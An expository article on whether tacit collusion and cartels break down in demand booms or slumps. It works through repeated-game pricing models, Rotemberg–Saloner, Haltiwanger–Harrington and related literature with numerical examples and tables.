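# Whether collusion breaks down in booms or in slumps

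## How collusion holds without a contract, and what counts as a breakdown

In collusion, rival firms keep prices above, or output below, the competitive level. Firms that openly agree to do this form a cartel. In tacit collusion, firms do not communicate, but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same for as long as it does. Colluding firms usually have no contract that a court would enforce, because antitrust law bans most open price-fixing and a tacit understanding has no terms to sue over. A firm that quietly cuts its price to take its rivals' customers therefore has little to fear from a court, but its rivals can cut their own prices in return.

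Whether collusion lasts therefore depends on how the quick profit from undercutting compares with the later profit that the undercutter would lose once the others responded. Both amounts change with the state of the market, and economists disagree about whether collusion fails when demand is high, when it is low, or when it has begun to fall. Competition authorities care about the answer when they judge mergers. The same comparison applies to other rivals who hold back without a binding agreement, such as AI developers who each delay a profitable release.

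### The repeated pricing game

The standard account starts from a simple market. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, describes it for two firms and then for any number. N firms sell the same good. Each unit costs every firm the same amount, c, and any one firm could supply the whole market. In each period the firms set their prices simultaneously. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, and firms that tie for cheapest split the buyers equally.

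If this market opened only once, the price would fall to c and no firm would earn a profit. At any higher price, each firm could undercut the others by a cent and take every customer, so c is the only price at which no firm could gain by changing its own.

When firms compete repeatedly, a firm that undercuts today can lose future profits. Suppose each firm charges the agreed high price as long as everyone has done so, and charges c forever after any undercutting. Let π be the profit that the whole industry earns in one period at the high price. A firm that goes along earns π/N every period, while a firm that undercuts by a cent earns almost all of π once and nothing afterwards.

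To compare a stream of payments with a single one, the firm needs a discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to a dollar next period against a dollar now. If it can borrow and lend at an interest rate R per period, then δ = 1/(1 + R), so that at 25 percent a dollar next period is worth 80 cents today. Going along is worth

π/N × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (N(1 − δ)),

and the firm prefers this to taking π at once whenever 1/(N(1 − δ)) is at least 1, which rearranges to

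δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest at which the firms can sustain full collusion. It is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. Two firms could therefore collude at interest rates up to 100 percent per period, but five could do so only up to 25 percent.

The condition compares a firm's one-period gain from cheating with its future loss, and adding firms raises the gain and lowers the loss. The gain is what a firm earns by undercutting today beyond its share of the collusive profit, or (1 − 1/N)π. The loss is the discounted collusive profit it gives up afterwards, δ/(1 − δ) × π/N. If π is $100 and there are two firms, a firm that cheats gains $50 and gives up $50 in every later period. With five firms it gains $80 and gives up only $20 in every later period, so it must care much more about the future for the threat to deter it.

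The threat must also be one that the firms would carry out. Permanent pricing at cost is credible because a firm whose rivals all charge c can do no better than charge c itself. Firms may be able to punish more harshly, for example by pricing below cost for a time, but this loses the punishers money too, so the threat is believable only if they have some further reason to carry it out.

The size of the market, π, appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Collusion is therefore no harder in a large market than in a small one, and a permanent doubling of the market leaves the critical discount factor unchanged. Demand matters only when today's π differs from the π that firms expect later, and the rest of the argument about booms and slumps follows from this.

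Taken literally, the condition is easy to meet. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, with prices reset every month, the monthly discount factor is about 0.992, and up to 126 firms could sustain the monopoly price. Real collusion is much more fragile, partly because rivals may be slow to respond. If a cheat could keep its lower price for a full year before the others responded, the same interest rate would support only eleven firms. The threat of entry also weakens collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues consider a case in which an outsider may enter in any later period and sell at cost for that period. If the chance of entry is one half in each period, the discount factor that two firms need to collude rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, because they have less future profit to protect.

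The discount factor can also change over time. In *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, Dal Bó (2007) found that collusive prices rise with its level and fall with its volatility. This complicates any test based on demand alone, since interest rates and the threat of bankruptcy also tend to move over the business cycle.

Above the threshold, the firms can sustain any price from cost up to the monopoly price. The theory doesn't determine which price they will reach, or whether they will collude at all, so evidence that the condition is met shows only that collusion is possible.

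### Two events with one name

In the game as it stands, no price war ever happens, because every firm sees every price and the threat of a war is enough to deter undercutting. Yet prices in real industries do sometimes collapse, and economists use the term "price war" in two quite different explanations of why.

In the older usage, a breakdown is a punishment. In a model that Edward Green and Robert Porter published in 1984, firms choose how much to produce and see the market price but not their rivals' output. A low price may mean that somebody has cheated or merely that demand was weak. When the price falls low enough, the firms price competitively for a while and then go back to colluding. They do this even though they know that nobody has cheated, because without the punishment each firm would cheat and blame weak demand.

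The other usage comes from Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*. In their model, all firms observe demand before setting prices, and they lower the collusive price when demand is high to limit the temptation to undercut. The firms make this cut together, not as a punishment. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, point out that the success of collusion varies in this model, but no actual price war occurs.

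Knittel and Lepore (2006), in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, distinguish "mild" price wars, in which firms keep colluding at a lower price, from "severe" ones, in which one firm undercuts another. They acknowledge in a footnote that a mild price war is not a return to non-cooperative pricing, and say they keep the term because Rotemberg and Saloner used it.

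The two 1984 models conflict much less than they seem to. Green and Porter's firms start a price war after demand turns out weak and none of them can tell why sales are poor. Rotemberg and Saloner's firms trim their price when they can all see that demand is strong. Both models could describe the same industry in different years. An economist who finds prices falling in a boom therefore has evidence about Rotemberg and Saloner's mechanism but little about Green and Porter's.

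Neither event is a full breakdown, in which at least one member no longer finds the arrangement worth keeping and the firms go back to competing with no plan to return to collusion. George Stigler, writing in 1964, took price wars to be full breakdowns. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of empirical work on cartels, report that researchers have struggled to tell whether a spell of low prices is the end of a cartel or the means by which it survives.

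The difficulty arises even when the records are unusually good. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein (1996) uses the archive of the bromine cartel, which includes signed agreements, letters between firms and internal memoranda from 1885 to 1914. Of the industry's six price wars in that period, Levenstein traces two mainly to trouble monitoring the agreement, the kind of problem Green and Porter had in mind, and four mainly to bargaining, in which a firm fought openly for a better share. The longest bargaining war began in 1905, lasted 201 weeks and lowered the price by 57 percent.

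She describes the monitoring wars as short and mild. The 1888 war fits, with a fall of about 4 percent over twelve weeks. The 1902 war was short, at six weeks, but it cut the price by 43 percent. In 1903 the firms were at war for 21 weeks, according to the trade press and their own papers, and the price did not fall at all. Someone with only the price series would have missed the 1903 war and could not have known why the firms fought the others.

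### High demand and rising demand

The meaning of "boom" also varies. Rotemberg and Saloner use it for a period of high demand. Knittel and Lepore follow a convention common in the later literature, in which demand grows in a boom and shrinks in a recession. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* uses the two words for phases of fast and slow growth, so demand may still be growing in a recession.

Suppose demand in a market runs 80, 100, 120, 100, 80 and then repeats. Demand is 100 in both the second and fourth periods, so a firm would gain the same amount by cheating in either. But it would lose more from a price war in the second period, when demand is about to rise, than in the fourth, when the next few periods are poor. The level of demand sets the one-period gain from cheating, while the future loss depends mostly on whether demand is rising or falling.

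| Demand now | Demand expected to | One-period gain | Future loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | stay high or rise | large | large |
| High | fall | large | small |
| Low | stay low or fall | small | small |
| Low | recover | small | large |

Collusion is most at risk in the second row, which is a boom by level and a slump by direction. Economists have used both labels for nearly the same point in the cycle. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, study a market with cyclical demand and conclude in their abstract that the gain from cheating is greatest in booms but that firms find it hardest to collude during recessions. Bernhardt and Rastad (2014), in *Country Cartels*, cite the same article for the claim that collusion is hardest to support at the peak. Ivaldi and colleagues, using their own simple cycle, find that the worst moment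 for collusion is the start of a recession, "when demand is still high but declining".

Rotemberg and Saloner's boom also belongs in the second row, though their firms cannot foresee a decline. They assume that demand in one period does not help predict later demand, so high demand is, on average, followed by lower demand. They say that if firms knew future demand would also be high, the threat of losing those profits might be enough to keep them colluding. They therefore disagree with the papers on foreseeable cycles less than the contrast between booms and slumps suggests.

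Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same terms. An older school of thought held that the danger to collusion comes when demand is low and expected to stay low (the third row).

### The older view, and the question it leaves

Before the models of the 1980s, most scholars of industry assumed that cartels break down in slumps. The best-known statement of this view is in the 1980 edition of F. M. Scherer's textbook *Industrial Market Structure and Economic Performance*, which says that "price cutting runs most rampant" among oligopolists with high fixed costs when business is bad, and gives rayon, cement and steel as examples. Rotemberg and Saloner quote the passage and call the view folklore. They accept that one could build a model in which recessions cause price wars, but say they reject the idea on the facts. Bernhardt and Rastad cite a 1998 survey in which most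 of the 113 experts still thought price wars were more likely when demand is low.

A cement kiln or steel mill costs a lot to own whether or not it runs, and comparatively little to run for another hour. In a slump it stands partly idle, and each extra order brings in far more than it costs to fill, which helps pay for the plant. Every firm therefore has a motive to cut its price slightly to win more orders, and if they all do, the collusive price no longer holds.

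As an argument about incentives, this has a gap, because a firm bears its fixed cost whether or not it undercuts, so that cost doesn't change what it gains by undercutting. For example, two firms collude at a price of $20 on a good that costs $10 a unit to make, and each also has a fixed cost of $300 per period. In normal times buyers want 100 units. Each firm sells 50, earns $500 over its unit costs and keeps $200 after the fixed cost. By undercutting, it could sell all 100 and keep $700, a one-period gain of $500. If demand halves, each firm sells 25 and loses $50 after the fixed cost. By undercutting, it could sell 50 and keep $200, a gain of $250, so in dollars the temptation in the slump is half what it was.

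The fixed cost does affect whether the firm is making a profit or a loss when it chooses. In the slump, $250 is the difference between the two. As Bernhardt and Rastad note, this is irrelevant to a company that cares only about expected profit and is in no danger of closing. But it matters to a company with debts falling due, or to an oil-exporting government that relies on the revenue to feed its citizens, because a dollar is worth more to them in a bad year than in a good one. Scherer's view needs an added assumption like this about the value of money in bad years.

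Scherer's argument could also rest on the collusive profits that a cheat would forfeit, which shrink too if the slump looks likely to last. In the example, a permanent halving of demand cuts the gain from cheating and the future loss by the same proportion, so a firm that cares only about profit is exactly as tempted as before. If firms expect the slump to end soon, the gain halves but the loss barely changes, and collusion should become easier to sustain. If they expect demand to fall further, the loss shrinks faster than the gain, and collusion becomes harder to sustain, as Scherer argues, even without the fixed costs.

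The same range of cases can occur in reverse in booms. So the models differ on whether the one-period gain from cheating or the future loss that follows it changes more as demand moves through the cycle.

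## The argument that booms break collusion

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, a firm's one-period gain from cheating rises with demand, while the future loss from cheating is the same in every period. Collusion is therefore hardest to sustain when demand is highest.

### Why the gain moves and the loss does not

The market and the threat are the same as above, except that demand now varies. At the start of each period, every firm learns how strong demand is, and then the firms set their prices.

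Let π(s) be the industry's profit at the monopoly price when demand is in state s. A firm that undercuts gains (1 − 1/N)π(s), which grows with demand. Let A be the industry's average profit per period under collusion, across booms and slumps. A firm that cheats gives up its share of A in every later period, a loss worth δ/(1 − δ) × A/N today. Because demand shocks are independent, a boom today doesn't change the odds of a boom tomorrow, so this loss is the same whether the firm cheats in a boom or a slump.

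The firms can hold the monopoly price as long as the gain is no larger than the loss, which rearranges to

π(s) ≤ B, where B = A × δ / ((1 − δ)(N − 1)).

The industry can earn at most B in any one period. In weak states the monopoly profit is below B, and the firms charge the monopoly price. The cutoff is the level of demand at which the monopoly profit equals B. In any stronger state, a firm would rather undercut the monopoly price and take the whole market once than keep its share.

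Above the cutoff the firms can still collude, but at a lower price. A firm that undercuts the collusive price can take the profit that the others would have earned at that price, so a price that holds industry profit down to B removes the incentive to undercut. If demand then rises a little more and the firms keep the same price, they sell more units at the same margin, profit rises above B, and undercutting becomes profitable again. They have to cut the price to bring profit back to B. The collusive price therefore falls steadily as demand rises beyond the cutoff, while industry profit stays flat.

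B depends on A, which in turn depends on how far the firms have to cut their price in booms. Rotemberg and Saloner therefore look for a self-consistent cutoff and, if there are several, take the highest, since it gives the firms the most profit. Such a cutoff exists if two conditions hold. The firms must be patient enough to collude at all, which again means a discount factor above 1 − 1/N. The strongest state must also be far enough above the average for the ceiling to matter, because otherwise the firms charge the monopoly price in every state.

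### An example with two firms

This example uses invented numbers, not numbers taken from Rotemberg and Saloner. Two firms have zero costs. In a slump, buyers want 20 − p units at a price of p dollars. In a boom there are twice as many buyers, who want 2(20 − p) units. Booms and slumps are equally likely in every period, whatever happened before. The monopoly price is $10 in both states, and at that price the industry earns $100 in a slump and $200 in a boom.

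If the firms always charge $10, each earns $75 in an average period. A firm that undercuts in a boom gains $100, so collusion lasts through a boom only if 75 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 100, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 4/7, or about 0.571. In a slump the gain is only $50, and a discount factor of 0.4 is enough. If demand never varied, the minimum would be 0.5.

The economist Jean Tirole presents a two-state version of the model in his textbook. With two firms and equally likely states, his formula for the critical discount factor is 2π₂/(3π₂ + π₁), where π₁ is the monopoly profit in the slump and π₂ is the monopoly profit in the boom. The critical discount factor lies between 1/2 and 2/3, however large the boom.

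Now let the discount factor be 0.55. At a constant price of $10, the future loss is $91.67, less than the $100 gain. The firms could lower the boom price until boom profit is $183.33, so that the gain is also $91.67. But they would then earn less in every future boom, which reduces the loss to $86.57, so they would have to lower the price again. The gain and the loss become equal, at $78.57 each, when boom profit falls to $157.14. The boom price is then about $5.37, and buyers take 29 units instead of 20.

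The price has to fall so far because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price. A cut from $10 to $9.50 lowers profit by only a quarter of one percent. The firms must cut the price by 46 percent to lower profit by 21 percent.

The firms leave the slump price at $10. Tirole shows that this is best for them because slump profit is part of what a firm would lose by cheating, so any cut in the slump price would also force a deeper cut in the boom price.

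| Discount factor | Slump price | Boom price | Industry profit in a boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.571 or more | $10 | $10 | $200 |
| 0.56 | $10 | $6.46 | $175 |
| 0.55 | $10 | $5.37 | $157 |
| 0.52 | $10 | $3.60 | $118 |
| 0.50 | $10 | $2.93 | $100 |
| below 0.50 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The example can also show the price falling as demand rises. The discount factor stays at 0.55, but demand now very occasionally takes some other value, too rarely to affect the average. With one and a half times as many buyers as in a slump, the monopoly profit is $150, which is under the ceiling, so the price stays at $10. With three times as many buyers, the price drops to about $3.10.

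### A price war without a fight

As in the basic game, no firm in this example ever cheats or is punished. Since the firms never carry out their threat, making it as severe as possible doesn't reduce their profits, which is why Rotemberg and Saloner assume that punishment lasts forever. The industry earns more in the boom ($157) than in the slump ($100), but in the boom its profit is further from the monopoly level.

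The boom price need not be lower than the slump price. It was lower in the example because a boom brought more buyers of the same kind, which left the monopoly price at $10. Suppose instead that each buyer is willing to pay more in a boom, so that demand is 30 − p. The monopoly price in the boom is then $15, with a profit of $225. At a discount factor of 0.575 the firms cannot sustain that price, so they charge about $11, which is still above the slump price of $10.

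Tirole says more generally that the boom price can be above or below the slump price, depending on demand. Ellison, in *Dynamic Competition*, slides for a graduate course at MIT, says that firms' markups are countercyclical for intermediate discount factors. That is right if the monopoly markup is the same in both states, but at the $11 price the markup rises a little. So countercyclical prices are evidence for the model, but procyclical prices do not refute it unless the economist can also estimate what a monopolist would have charged.

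This sort of collusion is also delicate. If the two firms in the example settled on a boom price of $6 instead of $5.37, each would gain $84 by cheating and lose about $82 later, so each would undercut the other. To avoid this, they have to arrive at nearly the right price without discussing it, and do so again whenever demand changes.

Rotemberg and Saloner therefore also consider firms that can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive price, a restriction they find intuitively appealing because it makes the strategies simpler. When demand is high, each firm knows that the monopoly price cannot hold, expects the others to compete, and so competes too. There is still a cutoff, but there the price drops straight to cost instead of falling gradually. Because the firms earn nothing in booms, they have less to lose by cheating in other periods, so the cutoff is lower than when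 they can choose any price.

In the example, this restriction eliminates collusion altogether. At a discount factor of 0.55, two firms that collude only in slumps earn an average of $25 each per period. A firm that cheats in a slump gains $50 and loses about $31 in future profits, so the firms compete in slumps too. The pattern Rotemberg and Saloner have in mind, with monopoly prices in ordinary times and competitive prices in booms, requires rarer booms. If only one period in ten is a boom, the future loss rises to $55, so the firms can charge $10 in slumps, but the price still falls to zero in a boom. Firms that could fine-tune their price would charge about $3.90 in the same boom.

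Rotemberg and Saloner use the restricted version to interpret historical price wars among American railroads and carmakers, in which prices seem to have switched between a collusive level and a competitive one. The version in which firms fine-tune their price doesn't produce such switches.

### How large the boom has to be

The discount factors in the example are unrealistically low for most industries. A factor of 0.55 means an interest rate of 82 percent per period. At ordinary interest rates and with monthly pricing, two firms could keep colluding through a boom of this size.

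The condition for a boom to matter is easier to judge when the interest rate R replaces the discount factor. The firms cannot hold the monopoly price in a boom if

boom profit / average profit > 1 / (R(N − 1)),

with both profits measured at the monopoly price. Suppose that R is 10 percent a year and rivals take a year to respond to a cheat. With nine firms, a boom that raises profit to more than 1.25 times the average is enough. With five firms it must exceed 2.5 times the average, and with two firms it must exceed ten times. If rivals respond within a month, the figure for two firms is about 125. So the model fits industries in which collusion is already close to failing, because there are many firms or because rivals are slow to react. Elsewhere only an exceptional boom would have any effect.

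A single large order can be exceptional in this way. Tirole therefore finds the argument plausible at the level of an industry, observing that cartels tend to break down when a big order arrives. A supplier that wins an order worth several years of normal sales gains more than its rivals can easily take back.

The threat may also be weaker than the model assumes. Rotemberg and Saloner concede that endless punishment is not compelling if the members of the industry change over time, and they use lower discount factors in their numerical examples to account for this. If two firms reset their prices once a year and would go back to colluding after a three-year price war, a boom that raised profit to about 2.5 times its average would be enough to force the price down, compared with ten times under endless punishment. A manager who expects to retire or change jobs soon would also discount later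 profits at more than the interest rate.

Booms can also add to other obstacles to collusion, such as price cuts that rivals cannot see. If the ability to discount secretly already makes cheating almost worthwhile, a modest boom may be enough to break the collusion.

Economists still don't fully know how secrecy and booms combine. Rotemberg and Saloner wanted to know whether punishments are more likely to start when everyone expects strong demand, but they found the question too difficult to solve. Ellison argues, in the lecture that goes with the slides, that collusion should still be harder in a boom, and that firms could respond by lowering their prices, accepting more frequent price wars, or some of both. Which of these happens would depend on the details of the model.

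### Rising costs

The result that price falls steadily beyond the cutoff assumes that a firm that undercuts can serve the whole market at the same cost per unit. In many industries, though, each extra unit costs more as a plant approaches full output, because of overtime and older machines. The firm will stop selling when the next unit would cost more than its price.

Suppose each of the two firms in the example can make 12 units at no cost, but any further unit costs more than it could sell for. At a price of $10, each firm sells 5 units in a slump, and a cheat could sell 10, gaining an extra $50. In a boom, each firm sells 10 units and a cheat could sell only 12, gaining an extra $20, so cheating is less tempting than in the slump.

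Rotemberg and Saloner themselves analyze a less extreme form of rising cost, with mixed results. When costs rise so steeply that a cheating firm would not serve the whole market, the temptation to cheat still grows with demand if the firms charge the monopoly price, because that price rises too. If they hold their price constant as demand rises, the temptation shrinks, because a cheating firm sells no more than before while a firm that keeps to the agreement sells more. When costs rise gently enough for a cheating firm to serve everyone, the temptation at the monopoly price grows with demand, as in the simple model.

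They solved one case numerically, with five firms, a straight-line demand curve and a marginal cost that rises with output. As demand strengthens, the price rises up to the cutoff and then falls. At the strongest levels of demand it rises again, because a firm that cheated would be unwilling to fill all the orders it could win.

Capacity limits matter for the dispute over slumps because the industries Scherer cited, such as cement and steel, have large plants whose costs climb steeply near full output. If a boom fills those plants, no firm gains much by undercutting, so these industries are among the less promising places to look for Rotemberg and Saloner's mechanism at the boom's peak. It could still operate in a milder boom that leaves some capacity idle.

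### Firms that choose quantities

In the second variant, firms decide how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take it all. Oil producers fit this description better than retailers do. To cheat, a firm has to produce more, which lowers the price of everything it sells. It cannot take the whole market by cutting its price slightly. The punishment is also milder, because firms that compete in quantities still earn some profit.

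Rotemberg and Saloner acknowledge that higher demand does not always make cheating more attractive. For example, a firm with a unit cost of $4 might be able to sell 20 extra units if it lets the price fall from $10 to $9. The extra units would earn it $100. If it was selling 50 units before, it would lose $50 on those and gain $50 overall. If a boom had raised its sales to 70 units and selling 20 more still required the same price cut, it would lose $70 on the original sales and gain only $30 overall.

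Their counterexample uses demand with a constant elasticity, so a 1 percent rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage. They choose it because the collusive price is then the same in strong and weak markets. They argue, as in the numbers above, that cheating brings the same extra sales in both markets but a larger loss on existing sales in the strong one.

This argument seems to have a gap. The extra sales are the same only if the boom adds an equal number of units at every price. A demand curve with constant elasticity keeps that elasticity only if it grows by an equal percentage at every price. The cheat's extra sales and its gain then grow by that percentage too. If the number of buyers doubles, the temptation to cheat doubles, just as it does when firms set prices.

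Rotemberg and Saloner also state a narrower proposition alongside the counterexample, and it does hold. When a boom adds the same number of units to demand at every price and the firms keep their price constant, cheating becomes less tempting. But firms would normally want to raise their price in such a boom. Rotemberg and Saloner show that when demand and costs are linear, cheating on the collusive output always becomes more attractive as demand rises, whatever the slopes. In strong markets, the firms therefore have to produce more than a monopolist would. In the numerical solution, the price still rises with demand, but beyond a certain point the gap between it and the monopoly price keeps growing.

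So in most of the cases they examine, a boom puts more strain on collusion. The claim that prices fall in a boom is much less secure, because it depends on firms competing in prices, on costs not rising too steeply, and on the boom doing little to raise the monopoly price.

### From one industry to the business cycle

Rotemberg and Saloner also wanted to explain why the outputs of different industries rise and fall together. They describe an economy with one competitive sector and one sector run by a few colluding firms. The colluding firms sell to consumers and to the competitive sector, which uses their product as an input.

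Suppose consumers want more of the colluding sector's product. If that sector were competitive with rising costs, or a monopoly, its price would rise. The competitive sector would then buy less of the input and produce less, so the two sectors' outputs would move in opposite directions. If the colluding firms instead cut their price to remove the temptation to cheat, the competitive sector buys more of the input and expands too, and the whole economy booms. When consumers' tastes shift back, the price rises and both sectors shrink. This happens in three of the four versions of the model. In the fourth, where firms choose quantities and can fine-tune them, the price still rises with demand.

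If booms happen because demand sometimes shifts toward colluding industries, the argument has an unusual implication for economic policy. A government that kept demand steady might do harm, because firms could then collude all the time and leave the economy in what Rotemberg and Saloner call "a permanent recession". If recessions instead come from a general fall in spending while wages stay fixed, firms collude more in those recessions and add to the damage, so keeping output steady at a high level has an extra benefit. Rotemberg and Saloner leave open which kind of cycle is more common. They also do not explain why demand would shift between sectors, beyond suggesting that money and interest rates affect purchases of durable goods such as cars.

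Rotemberg and Saloner made the claim more cautiously over time. In the abstract of their 1984 working paper, they wrote that the mechanism explains why outputs move together over the business cycle. In the journal version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), they dropped the business cycle from the title and wrote in the abstract only that price cuts by such industries "may have macro consequences".

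The effect could move a whole economy only if price cuts in booms were common across concentrated industries. Rotemberg and Saloner offered evidence from cement prices and manufacturing margins that they are. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, an early test on US manufacturing industries, found only partial support. Prices moved against the cycle more in industries with high margins, but the largest price declines in concentrated industries showed little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions.

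## What changes when firms can foresee demand

Firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model cannot use this year's demand to predict next year's, but many real firms can foresee some changes. Hotel owners know when the summer will end, and a steelmaker in a construction boom has some idea of how many projects are still to come. Haltiwanger and Harrington therefore replaced the independent shocks with a cycle that firms know in advance. Demand rises to a single peak, falls to a trough and then repeats the cycle forever. Their model is otherwise like the basic pricing game, with identical firms, a constant unit cost and no profits after collusion breaks down.

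When firms can foresee the demand cycle, the future loss from cheating changes from period to period, as the gain does, because profits in the next few periods count the most.

### A cycle with four phases

Suppose two firms have a discount factor of 0.6, and their industry's monopoly profit cycles through $100, $150, $200 and $150. This example is invented, not taken from Haltiwanger and Harrington.

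A firm that cheats gains the other firm's half of the profit, which is $50, $75, $100 and $75 in the four phases. If it cheats in the rising phase, it loses the profit it would have earned by continuing to collude: $100 at the peak, then $75, $50 and $75, repeated in every later cycle. With a discount factor of 0.6 per period, this loss is worth about $124.

| Phase | Industry profit | One-period gain | Future loss | Critical discount factor |
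|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trough | $100 | $50 | $119 | 0.38 |
| Rising | $150 | $75 | $124 | 0.47 |
| Peak | $200 | $100 | $106 | 0.59 |
| Falling | $150 | $75 | $101 | 0.53 |

The last column gives the lowest discount factor at which a firm would collude in each phase, if it expected the monopoly price to hold in all other phases.

A firm that cheats gains $75 in either the rising or the falling phase, because demand is the same in both. But its future loss is $124 if it cheats while demand is rising and only $101 if it cheats while demand is falling, because the next period is the peak in the first case and the trough in the second. Haltiwanger and Harrington's argument centers on this comparison at equal demand.

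Of the four phases, though, collusion is weakest at the peak. The loss from cheating exceeds the gain by only $6 there, compared with $26 in the falling phase, because the gain is so much larger at the peak. The firms can hold the monopoly price throughout the cycle only if their discount factor is at least 0.59, the minimum needed at the peak.

If the same four profit levels occurred at random, the future loss would be $112.50 in every phase. Knowing the cycle raises the loss in the trough and the rising phase and lowers it at the peak and in the falling phase. It also makes full collusion slightly harder, since the firms would need a discount factor of only 0.57 with random demand. Collusion is hardest to sustain at the peak in both cases, but firms that know the cycle also know that demand will fall next.

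### Why the weak point is never on the way up

The ranking of the phases does not depend on these numbers. Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, adapts Haltiwanger and Harrington's proof, which covers any cycle with a single peak, even if demand rises and falls at different speeds or for different lengths of time.

For every period in which demand is rising, there is a period at the peak or after it in which collusion is harder to sustain. That period is the last one before demand falls below its level in the rising period. A firm gains at least as much by cheating then as it does by cheating in the rising period. Demand between the two periods is at least as high as in the rising period, and demand in the rest of the cycle is no higher. A firm that cheats while demand is rising therefore loses the collusive profits from the high-demand periods first,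 while a firm that cheats in the later period loses those from the low-demand periods first. Because firms discount future profits, the firm that cheats in the later period loses less.

The proof relies on firms earning zero profit after collusion breaks down. If firms earn some profit during a price war, and more when demand is strong, the loss from cheating may not be larger when demand is rising. Fabra shows that the result reverses when capacity limits are tight enough.

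Competitive profits that vary with demand do not always have this effect. In *Collusion and Antitrust Filings over the Business Cycle*, Khan and Strathearn (2018) have firms choose quantities instead of prices, so firms still earn a profit when they compete. With a straight-line demand curve and a constant unit cost, the profits from colluding, competing and cheating all grow in the same proportion when demand strengthens. For example, when each of two colluding firms earns $72, each would earn $64 by competing, and a cheat would earn $81. The cheat gains $9 now and loses $8 in a later period of equal demand. If stronger demand doubles all three profits, the gain becomes $18 and the loss becomes $16. The loss therefore still depends on how strong demand will be in the next few periods, and Khan and Strathearn again find that, at the same level of demand, cheating is more profitable when demand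 is falling than when it is rising. They add that firms gain more by starting a cartel when demand is rising, for the same reason.

### At the peak or just after it

Haltiwanger and Harrington's "during recessions" and Bernhardt and Rastad's "at the peak" differ partly because of how periods are classified. In Fabra's version the boom ends one period before the peak, so the peak is the first period of the recession, and a breakdown there is both "at the peak" and "during a recession".

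How quickly demand falls after the peak also affects when collusion is hardest to sustain. In the four-phase example, demand falls by a quarter immediately after the peak, which sharply reduces the gain from cheating. Real demand often turns more gradually. Suppose industry profit runs $100, $115, $150, $185, $200, $185, $150, $115. At the peak, a firm that cheats gains $100 and loses $116. One period later, it gains $92.50 and loses $100, so the margin of safety has halved. The gain has fallen only slightly because demand is still close to its highest level. The loss has fallen further because the trough is one period nearer and the future profit at stake no longer includes the firm's $92.50 share of this period's profit. Full collusion therefore requires a discount factor of 0.58 in the period after the peak, compared with 0.56 at the peak.

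In a slower cycle the weak point comes later still. If profit moves between the same low and high in a smooth wave lasting 24 periods, collusion is weakest in the sixth period after the peak, when demand is halfway down and falling fastest. Fabra finds that, when firms have plenty of capacity, the weak point can fall anywhere from the peak to the last period of the decline, depending on the demand curve and the cycle. The proof therefore shows that the weak point never comes while demand is rising, but it doesn't establish how high demand is at that point.

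Collusion is also easier to sustain when cycles are slower. In the 24-period wave, two firms need a discount factor of about 0.54, slightly above the 0.5 they would need with constant demand, because profit never drops much from one period to the next. If rivals respond to cheating within a month and the business cycle takes several years, a foreseeable recession adds little to the temptation to cheat. It matters mainly for firms that can barely sustain collusion anyway, or in industries where demand collapses quickly.

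### Prices over the cycle

When the firms cannot hold the monopoly price in some phase, they can lower the price there until cheating no longer pays, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. To put prices on the four-phase example, suppose that costs are zero, that buyers in the trough want 20 − p units at a price of p dollars, and that there are one and a half times as many buyers in the middle phases and twice as many at the peak. The monopoly price is then $10 throughout. The highest prices that the two firms can sustain are:

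| Discount factor | Trough | Rising | Peak | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 0.56 | $10 | $10 | $6.56 | $10 |
| 0.54 | $10 | $10 | $5.53 | $8.88 |
| 0.52 | $10 | $6.89 | $4.10 | $5.94 |
| 0.50 | $10 | $4.23 | $2.93 | $4.23 |

At a discount factor of 0.54 or 0.52, the price is lower in the falling phase than in the rising phase, although the firms have the same number of buyers in both. This prediction of Haltiwanger and Harrington's model is the most useful one for testing it, because an economist can compare two periods with equal demand without estimating what a monopolist would have charged. Knittel and Lepore describe the price in the rising phase as only weakly higher, meaning that it can also be the same, as it is in the first two rows.

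Prices can also be countercyclical, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. Haltiwanger and Harrington find that, for a range of discount factors, firms lower their prices as demand rises. Knittel and Lepore add that very patient firms price procyclically. Such firms can charge the monopoly price in every phase, so their prices rise in a boom if a monopolist's would. In the example, a monopolist would always charge $10, so these firms' price stays flat.

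Haltiwanger and Harrington also ran numerical simulations, in which firms were more likely to price countercyclically during recessions than during booms. The row for 0.54 has the same pattern. As demand falls, the price rises at each step, from $5.53 to $8.88 to $10. As demand recovers, the price stays at $10 for one step and then drops at the peak. The firms have to cut their price in the phases around the weak point, and more of those phases lie in the recession because the weak point is at the peak or after it.

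Prices could rise during a recession even in an industry where collusion is weakest in recessions. They rise in the later part of the decline because the gain from cheating is shrinking and the recovery is getting closer.

### Demand that tends to persist

Few firms know the whole future path of demand. More often they know only that a good year makes another good year more likely. We can see how much this matters by returning to the two firms from the discussion of independent shocks, whose industry earns $100 in a slump and $200 in a boom, and giving each state a fixed chance of lasting into the next period.

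| Chance that a boom or slump lasts another period | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.587 |
| 50 percent (independent shocks) | 0.571 |
| 80 percent | 0.540 |
| 95 percent | 0.512 |

With independent shocks and a discount factor of 0.55, the firms had to cut the boom price from $10 to $5.37. If a boom has an 80 percent chance of lasting into the next period, the future loss from undercutting during a boom rises from about $92 to $104. This exceeds the $100 gain from undercutting, so the firms can keep the price at $10. The longer they expect the boom to last, the closer the market comes to one with constant demand, for which the critical discount factor is 0.5.

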